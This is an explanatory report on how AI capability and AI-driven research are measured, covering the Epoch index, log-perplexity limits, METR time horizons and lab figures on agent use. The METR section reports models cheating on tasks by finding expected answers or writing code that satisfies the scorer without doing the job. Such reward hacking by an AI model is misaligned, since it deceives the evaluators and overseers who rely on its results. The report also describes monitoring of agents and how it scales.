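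- A new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty.

The new model is rated 40 points above the old one, but they have no test in common, so the comparison depends on the middle model. If the middle model's developer had trained it on problems very like those in the hard benchmark, and it had scored 50% instead of 27%, the hard benchmark would have looked 10 points easier. The new model would then have been rated 30 points above the old one instead of 40, even though its own score was the same. The real index has many such links, so a distortion in any one of them matters less.

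The scores determine only differences in ability, so Epoch had to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. On its scale, GPT-4 has about 126 points, GPT-5 has 150 and GPT-6 Astra has 167. A point doesn't correspond directly to an amount of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR measured. By that rule, Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 would mean a horizon about ten times as long. Naam criticizes how people use the rule because he finds that such conversions greatly overstate what AI achieves in real research.

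Even within the index, it's doubtful that a point always represents the same amount of improvement. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts AI scores with temperature, where one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. No measure of AI capability has units like that. According to the essay, a small gain in a benchmark score can be a very large gain in capability, or the reverse. The logistic curve in the ECI stretches the ends of each benchmark, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. That is sensible, but a different formula would change the shape of the graph.

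The index also misses whatever its benchmarks don't test. If most of them test mathematics and code, a model can score higher on the ECI without getting better at anything else. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that performance may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Because the ECI is a single number, it also hides how uneven a model's abilities are, as does the total score that Hendrycks and colleagues distrust.

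### What log-perplexity measures

Time horizons and the ECI both measure what a finished model can do. Pachocki's proposal, in a post that OpenAI published in November 2026, applies to the model as it stands after pretraining. Developers test how well it predicts text that they kept out of the training data. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

Log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token) over all N tokens

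Here p(token) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, so the log-perplexity is 2.30 / 3, or 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or 2.15, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

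Pachocki gave several levels for OpenAI's models. The table converts them to perplexity, assuming the usual natural logarithm.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | What Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Productive use of chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A later model he did not name | "Groundbreaking" results on open problems in mathematics |
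| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Future models | Further transformative capabilities, as yet unknown |

He links levels below 0.8 to transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Small differences in level add up because they apply to every token. A model at 0.76 gives the correct continuation of a thousand-token file a probability about 10^100 times higher than a model at 0.99 does.

Pachocki argues for prediction error as a measure because researchers have been able to track it from GPT-2 to today's models, whereas no benchmark has been useful for both. He also thinks models gain surprising new abilities mainly by becoming better predictors. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began to solve one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027.

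He therefore proposed that developers agree on a series of limits, defined by perplexity together with other measurements. No company would go beyond the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other models read an AI's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He also wants companies to agree on how to test models in the 0.68–0.70 range, and how to challenge each other's arguments that those models are safe, before anyone uses them.

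### Objections to perplexity as a yardstick

The most serious objection is that perplexity leaves out everything after pretraining. Pachocki concedes this, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that Pachocki's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over that period, time horizons rose from four minutes to about six hours. A company could therefore have stayed well within a limit based on perplexity alone while its models became far more capable. This is presumably why Pachocki wants other measurements alongside it.

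Scores are also difficult to compare between companies because they depend on the test data and on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. OpenAI's test data is unusual because it is the company's internal code, as The Free Press Journal reported. Pachocki admits that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. To see the tokenizer's effect, suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's errors add up to 900, giving a log-perplexity of 0.90. If a second model has the same total error but its tokenizer splits the file into 900 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.00. The second model looks worse, though it predicts the file equally well.

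Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's tokenizer and, with permission, its test data. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, reported 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base, which put it in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies don't have Microsoft's access. Suleyman suggested they might report bits per byte, which divides the total error by the size of the file instead of the number of tokens. They would still need common test data.

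The shape of OpenAI's graph is also disputed. The graph is nearly flat for years and then falls steeply in 2026, and Toby Ord worries that this shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports the worry, doubts it but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI has acknowledged that it kept back only a small amount of data for testing. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer uses longer tokens, the change would have hidden some real progress around that time and made the graph look too flat. It would explain much less of the steep fall in 2026, which came long after.

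The link between levels and abilities is weaker than it looks in the table. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. He matched them afterwards, using models from one company. As Mowshowitz notes, almost everything about these models was improving at the same time, so the breakthrough in mathematics need not have come from better prediction. The forecast for 0.68–0.70 is vague because Pachocki does not know what the new abilities will be.

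Log-perplexity also has a floor above zero, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. The graph would flatten near the floor even if each small gain meant a larger increase in ability. A reader who saw only the graph could mistake that for a slowdown in progress.

### Why measurement is failing at the top

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and it has been running out of the latter. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 extended from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration at that time could have been real or a statistical artefact.

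The estimate relied on very few long tasks. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, the suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Two more successes would raise the score on these tasks by about 10 percentage points, and the Opus 4.5 example showed that a gain of this size can double a horizon. The author also thinks the horizon understated what agents could do when the work was very precisely specified. Agents had produced an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, work that would have taken a person weeks or months.

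Marcus disputes the claim that Mythos "broke" the graph. He points out that the graph has plenty of room left if METR requires 80% success, and more at 95%. That is true, and the 80% horizon of Mythos was only about 4 hours. But a high pass mark needs tasks with very few errors. If one task in twenty has a faulty scoring program, even a perfect model can't reliably get above 95%.

Cheating makes the estimates even less reliable. An agent may find the expected answers, or write code that satisfies the scoring program without doing the job. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimated horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate, but neither choice is obviously right, because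 a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. With a slope like that of Opus 4.5, raising the success rate on 11-hour tasks from 50% to 75% is enough to raise the horizon from 11 hours to about 71.

Benchmarks with answer keys fail in a simpler way. Once models get nearly everything right, the benchmark can no longer show how much better the next model is. When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and in June 2026 published a corrected Tier 4 set with 43 problems instead of the original 50. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but they can't explain most of the rise.

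*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra was also close to saturating tasks that a model has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Its 50% time horizon on these tasks was roughly estimated at between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

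Harder tests are possible but expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, cost $100,000. Tests made of long tasks cost more because people have to do the tasks first. At $150 an hour, paying two people to spend a month (160 hours each) on a task costs $48,000. Fifty such tasks would cost $2.4 million before any model attempted one, and some of the people would fail at their tasks.

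METR has also tried a measure with no maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human starts to achieve more improvement than an AI agent for the same money. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six models each got up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and the test covers only one contest, but the measure includes the cost of failed ideas and computing, which a pass rate leaves out.

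### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published a broader revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated publicly available models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". METR still measured difficulty by how long a task takes people, but it added tasks that would take far longer than those in the earlier suite, and tasks that were more open-ended.

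Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

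Models are probably weak on open-ended tasks because reinforcement learning needs quick, clear checks, whereas success in choosing a research direction may be hard to define and take months to confirm. The central question for MIT Technology Review is how far progress on easily checked tasks carries over to such work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by this weakness.

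The longer tasks give METR more room to measure strong models, but they bring back the problem of human times, because METR had to estimate how long many of them would take people. Overestimating every task by the same factor would not affect the growth rate, but overestimating only the longest ones by a factor of two would make the newest models appear to have gained an extra doubling. Fithian had recommended in October that readers look at time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix to diagnostics.

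The judgment tests have the opposite problem to FrontierMath. A model scores zero if none of its designs is useful, even if one came close. This shows METR that the models fell short, but METR will need a finer scale, such as a ranking of the failed designs, to see whether they are improving.

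## How much AI research do the laboratories say their systems do?

METR's tests use tasks that METR chose, so they can't show how much of a laboratory's own research its models carry out. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each released some of this evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes such evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". The companies' headline percentages range from 26% to more than 80%, largely because the companies count different things.

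### OpenAI's automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of building an "automated research intern". On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded. It uses the term for a system that handles well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

This is a fairly modest claim. If the tasks are well defined, someone has already chosen the question and decided what would count as an answer, and human direction allows people to step in along the way. The definition also includes no minimum success rate, so a system that finished one three-day task in four could arguably qualify.

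OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher, which it describes as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) under human supervision. This system would therefore fall short of full recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach safely.

### How much the agents run

The September report's most quoted figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, as of mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, added up over all the agents researchers run at once. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the human total.

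The number measures how long the agents run, not how much they accomplish. A researcher who runs four agents for two hours each gets one agent-workday, whether the agents find four bugs or all follow the same false lead. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, warned that the number may sound like three additional researchers for every human one.

OpenAI published an update on 18 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), each researcher was by then running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The 3.1 figure is per workday, so the two can't be compared directly. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per workday, so use may have more than doubled in two months.

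Spending rose even faster. The September figures below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the others come from OpenAI's two reports.

| | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

These are the list prices that outside customers would pay, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Switching to a more expensive model would raise the numbers even if the agents did no more work. In the September report, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

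Some coverage made figures like these sound much more impressive. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports "output for the typical research employee rising 124-fold since December". The sentence is about growth in agent use, so "output" probably means the text and code that agents generate. It is very unlikely to mean that a typical employee now does 124 times as much research.

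OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But it notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, and more computing power allows more experiments with or without agents.

The best evidence in the September report that agents have taken over real work may be an anecdote about office hours, which several teams used to hold to help colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people. This evidence doesn't depend on grading by an AI, but it covers only troubleshooting. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote.

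That last finding comes from sorting the agents' tokens with a classification by Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The classification is modelled on O\*NET, a system that classifies the tasks in different occupations. Token counts are a poor guide to importance, since a program can take thousands of tokens and a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence. Planning would therefore make up a small share of the tokens even if agents did a lot of it.

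### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI's success rates come closer to measuring work done. In the November report, also called *Research acceleration*, the company estimated that in October agents independently completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Three of the rates below come from OpenAI's summary, and the rates for technical questions and for environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

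| Task | Autonomous success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Agents are much better at monitoring a training run than at launching one. Monitoring involves comparing the run with what should be happening, while launching requires getting many settings right across many machines. The low rate for environments matters because environments supply the problems and checkers for reinforcement learning, so mistakes in them can teach a model the wrong thing.

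Success rates differ less between broader categories of work. TechRadar reports that from August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks.

The 46% success rate covers only the tasks that researchers gave to agents, so it doesn't measure the share of OpenAI's research that agents do. If a researcher has ten three-hour tasks and delegates five, agents working at this rate will finish about 2.3 of them unaided, or 23% of the ten. The rate excludes the other five, which may well be the ones that the researcher thought an agent would do badly.

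### How OpenAI times and grades the tasks

OpenAI explained its basic approach in September. Naam notes that the company updated its methodology for the November report, so the two sets of figures may not form one continuous series. The September analysis worked roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI took records of researchers' work with coding agents, covering most but not all of their use.
2. It sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person.
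3. An "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines the records, looked for evidence of how each task had turned out.
4. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In the chart of success over time, it also left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

The main advantage over METR's method is that researchers needed these tasks done, and the tasks were not designed for automatic scoring. But OpenAI has to estimate the time a human would need and the result, both of which METR can often measure.

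If the time estimates are too high, some easy tasks are grouped with harder ones. For example, if an estimate is 50% too long, a task that would take a person 90 minutes is counted as a two-to-four-hour task, and agents are more likely to complete it than one that does take that long. A constant error of this kind would inflate the rates in both March and October, so it would affect the rates themselves more than the increase between them.

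Leaving out uncertain outcomes could matter more. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear. The published rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Unclear outcomes are probably most common in open-ended work, where even people find it hard to tell whether an idea has worked. The published rates would then mostly describe work that is easy to check, which is also the work models do best.

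An AI grader can also accept work that only looks finished. According to TechRadar, agents often need close supervision because apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. If people correct the work after the classifier has recorded a success, the success rate is too high. The rate could also be too low, since some researchers may set tasks that nobody could complete as written.

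The two reports also treat human help differently. In September, OpenAI counted tasks as successful even if a person had stepped in, and people had stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The November rates are for agents working on their own. For example, if agents succeeded at 60 of 100 long tasks but needed help with 35 of those 60, the success rate would be 60% by the September standard and 25% by the November one.

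### Could the rate rise without better models?

OpenAI cautioned, according to Infobae, that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. For example, if researchers delegated only monitoring training runs (79% success by OpenAI's figures) and writing inference code (25%), the overall success rate would rise as monitoring's share of the tasks grew, even if the models never improved.

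- In March, 30 of every 100 tasks are monitoring and 70 are code. The overall rate is 0.30 × 79% + 0.70 × 25%, or about 41%.
- By October, researchers have learned what agents are good at, and 60 of every 100 tasks are monitoring. The overall rate is 0.60 × 79% + 0.40 × 25%, or about 57%.

The rate has gone up by 16 points, although the agents are no better at anything.

Something like this may have happened. Between January and August, OpenAI saw notable increases in agents' work on technical help and on monitoring runs, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates in the November data. But grouping the tasks by length removes part of the effect, because many technical questions would take a person a few minutes and so don't count towards the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks.

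The mix of tasks would have to change a great deal to explain the whole rise. In the two-task example, about 43 of every 100 tasks would have to switch from code to monitoring to produce the same 23-point rise as the real one, which seems like a lot for seven months.

The bias can also go the other way. When agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI found that delegation of higher-level tasks was becoming more common. The 46% figure could therefore overstate or understate the agents' progress. OpenAI could narrow this down by testing the October models on a fixed sample of March tasks, or by recalculating the October rate with March's mix of tasks. Better models are the more likely cause of most of the rise, since the rate for longer tasks nearly tripled over the same months.

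### Who had the ideas for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra?

Success rates show little about who decides what to try, so OpenAI asked the researchers who worked on its recent models where the main ideas came from. Infobae reports that the pretraining researchers for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central, though models helped implement those ideas.

This can be consistent with the company's statement at the launch, reported by InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that earlier models had played an essential role in the training. Models could have monitored the training runs, fixed the code and answered technical questions for months without contributing a central idea.

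The answers changed slightly for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

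These answers rely on the memories of a limited group of people. It is hard to divide the credit for an idea that came out of a conversation, and researchers may prefer to think the idea was theirs. But a company that wanted to exaggerate its progress towards automated research would be unlikely to publish these answers. The answers also fit the complaints in the same report that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close review. One pretraining researcher thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

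OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement under its safety framework. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it was the first model with that rating the company had released publicly. The rating is about what the model can do, and it doesn't imply that the model supplied the ideas behind its own development.

### The work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic introduced a prototype measure of how AI and people divide the work, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, which runs from AL0 to AL5. The table follows Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, except for the AL3 share, which is "more than 90%" minus 26%.

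| Level | Who does what | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | From no AI involvement up to limited help | Less than 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without people | None |

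Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. That is a large rise, but a fixed threshold can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose Claude could do 60% of a typical task in February and 75% in August, and the line between "large parts" and "most" is at about 70%. This moderate improvement would move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time. Claude could also improve a lot within AL3 without changing the 26%.

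To build the index, Anthropic examined internal work records, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It then used its own models to rate the work. This is practical, since nobody could read all those records, but it means Claude helped determine how much of the work was credited to Claude. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists this among the difficulties the company acknowledges, along with the lack of a standard method.

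A rater that was always somewhat generous would overstate the level, and could also overstate the growth if many tasks were near the cutoff. The records may also be uneven. If staff discuss their failures with Claude on Slack but not their routine successes, or the reverse, the ratings will be skewed. The result also depends on how Anthropic weighs a ten-minute fix against a month of planning.

Anthropic wants other laboratories to be able to reproduce the index and outsiders to validate it, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). It also plans to publish new values regularly, but on 21 November Infobae was still citing the value for August. METR studied Anthropic's research separately in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most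 informative.

Even if Claude led all the work, Anthropic would not have reached full RSI, because a person still supervises at AL4. But that person can't follow each step, because there are too many agents. About 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If that number held around the clock, it would equal 90,000 of OpenAI's eight-hour agent-workdays every day. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those cases a week reach a human reviewer. Apart from these safety checks, the researchers who assigned the work also look at the results.

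### Claude's share of the code

Anthropic's best-known figure, which predates the index, comes from *When AI builds itself*. The company reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

Claude could write over 80% of the code and still lead only 26% of the research, although the two figures are three months apart. If a researcher specifies a change in detail and corrects Claude's code twice, Claude may have written all the code, but the task is probably at AL3. A lot of research work, such as choosing a question or deciding that a result is too good to be true, also involves no merged code.

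Claude's share of the code can be high even if people write as much as before. If people still write 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80%. The share also doesn't measure whether the extra 400 lines are useful. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so some of the time people save on writing code now goes into reading it.

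The essay also included data on judgment, which is closer to what OpenAI's researchers consider a human strength. According to a summary by gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next step models chose in research sessions with the step a person had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is a real gain if the comparison was fair, but choosing the next step in a session someone has already planned is a much smaller decision than choosing what to work on for the next six months.

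### Google's single snapshot

Google DeepMind released similar data with Gemini 4 Argon, its frontier model of September 2026. Naam describes a chart much like OpenAI's, with success rates for tasks of different lengths inside the company, and calculates from it that the models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether Google's agents are improving. Nor does it establish that they are worse than OpenAI's, because the two companies may give their agents different work and grade it differently.

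### What the figures count and leave out

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (August) | Hours that agents ran | Whether they achieved anything |
| OpenAI: $2,400 a day (October) | The median researcher's agent use at list prices | OpenAI's actual costs, and the value of the work |
| OpenAI: 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks (October) | Delegated tasks that agents finished on their own | Tasks that people kept, and changes in what they delegate |
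| Infobae, on OpenAI: people supplied nearly all the core ideas | Whom researchers credit for the ideas they named | Smaller contributions, and ideas that nobody mentioned |
| Mint, on Anthropic: Claude leads 26% (August) | Work that Claude mostly completes under supervision, as rated by Anthropic's models | How much faster the research goes |
| Anthropic: more than 80% of merged code (May) | Code by Claude that the company accepted | Who planned and reviewed it, and research that needs no code |
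| Naam, on Google: success by task length | Tasks inside Google during one period | Any change over time |

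## Why do success rates on real research tasks fall short of benchmark results?

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, although METR had already estimated an older model's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam, tried to measure this gap. Two months earlier, Naam had written a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). He argues that AI is far less capable at real research than the best-known charts imply, and that the gap is growing.

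### How Naam gets his numbers

Google and OpenAI have both published agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths, and the rates fall as the tasks get longer. Naam looks for the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. That length is about nine minutes at Google, and Naam gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI.

Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure because researchers sometimes give agents tasks that are ambiguous or impossible, and because the agents' tools sometimes break. If, for example, one task in ten is impossible, an agent that completes 80% of the possible tasks completes only 72% of all tasks. Its true 80% horizon is therefore the task length at which the recorded rate is 72%, which is longer than the length at which the recorded rate is 80%. Naam accepts that the right adjustment is uncertain, but says that his conclusions don't change much.

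For the benchmark figures, Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR's 80% time horizon, using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. The last row of this table multiplies his task lengths by his ratios.

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on company tasks | About 9 minutes | 16 minutes, adjusted |
| How many times longer the benchmark estimate is | 41 | 33 |
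| Implied benchmark estimate | About 6 hours | About 9 hours |

Other estimates are even further from the company data. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the ECI to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, projected that models would by now complete tasks that take months. Naam calculates that it overestimated the length of real tasks that models could complete by a factor of more than 100. He adds that the project has since updated its forecasts and had warned from the start that benchmark times and real working times could differ a lot.

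### Newcomers, insiders and broken tasks

METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem. Someone who works on the same code every day can often finish much faster, up to ten times faster according to an estimate Naam cites. The company figures presumably refer to people who know the work. A task that takes METR's tester two hours might then take an OpenAI engineer 12 minutes, so its measured length would depend on the method used.

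Naam replies, correctly, that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. But a tenfold correction would reduce them to factors of about 3.3 and 4.1, or roughly two doublings, so this objection could account for most of the gap. The correction would not make the agents more useful to the companies. A laboratory that wants to automate its research has to compare agents with its own staff, so Naam is right to use the insiders' times for that purpose.

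Broken and impossible tasks also distort the comparison, especially when the required success rate is high. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gave time horizons of 27 minutes at 80% success and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%. If 15% of tasks of every length were impossible, the model would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would fall to under three minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall only to about two and a half hours. A small error in Naam's adjustment could therefore change his estimate a lot.

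But impossible tasks can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October. Their success rate on the possible tasks would be 80% only if more than 40% of the tasks were impossible, and even then their horizon would be only about three hours instead of nine.

Changes in what researchers delegate could also distort the result. If they give better models harder tasks of the same length, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the agents' ability. This distortion matters most for Naam's claim about growth.

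### Is the gap widening?

Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. But between March and October, OpenAI's reported success rates doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Both can be true because the answer depends on the pass mark. The table below shows the result of fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's published success rates, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

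| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's long-run rate of seven months but slower than the rise from 3 to 12 hours in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30% over the whole period. Each curve has only two points, so the 80% values are extrapolated far beyond the data, while the 50% values are much closer to it. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because this calculation leaves out his adjustment.

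This pattern could arise if agents got much better at long tasks but still failed a fairly constant share of all tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions or careless mistakes. So Naam's claim that the gap is widening looks plausible at 80% but much weaker at 50%.

The 50% horizon is a reasonable guide when results are easy to check, and OpenAI's researchers value agents even though they often fail. Infobae reports that in a small internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having both a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

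Hanania used Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to argue against a critic who had predicted very short timelines by extrapolating METR's horizons and the ECI. The chart is good evidence that "12 hours" on a benchmark does not mean 12 hours of a company's work. It is weaker evidence that progress is slow, because success on the longer tasks rose quickly.

### Well-specified and messy tasks

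If differences in timing explain much but not all of the gap, the rest must come from the tasks themselves. A well-specified task might be "make this function run in under two seconds without failing these tests." A messy version would be "evaluations are too slow, please fix that." Given the messy version, the agent has to find out which evaluations matter and what it is allowed to change. It may also need to learn that a colleague tried the obvious fix last month and it corrupted the results.

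Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asked why people still wrote their own emails when the best models had time horizons of about an hour, longer than most emails take to write. It attributed this partly to the models' unreliability, but also noted that METR's tasks, unlike most real work, have definite endings and need little outside context.

Lee adds that workplace tasks depend on one another and on other people. Goals change during the work, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did it well. Reinforcement learning needs clear checks, so models also get little practice at work like this.

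*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) took long, well-specified tasks from three existing benchmarks and removed some of the information that an agent relied on, which could concern the goal, a constraint, an input or the background. Pu, Lee and Denton then ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing information made a difference, and ended up with 285 tasks.

In some trials the agents could ask a simulated user for help, but in a real company every question interrupts someone. The frontier models varied widely in how well they recovered. They differed most in the quality of their questions, how often they asked unnecessarily, and how often they misunderstood the answer.

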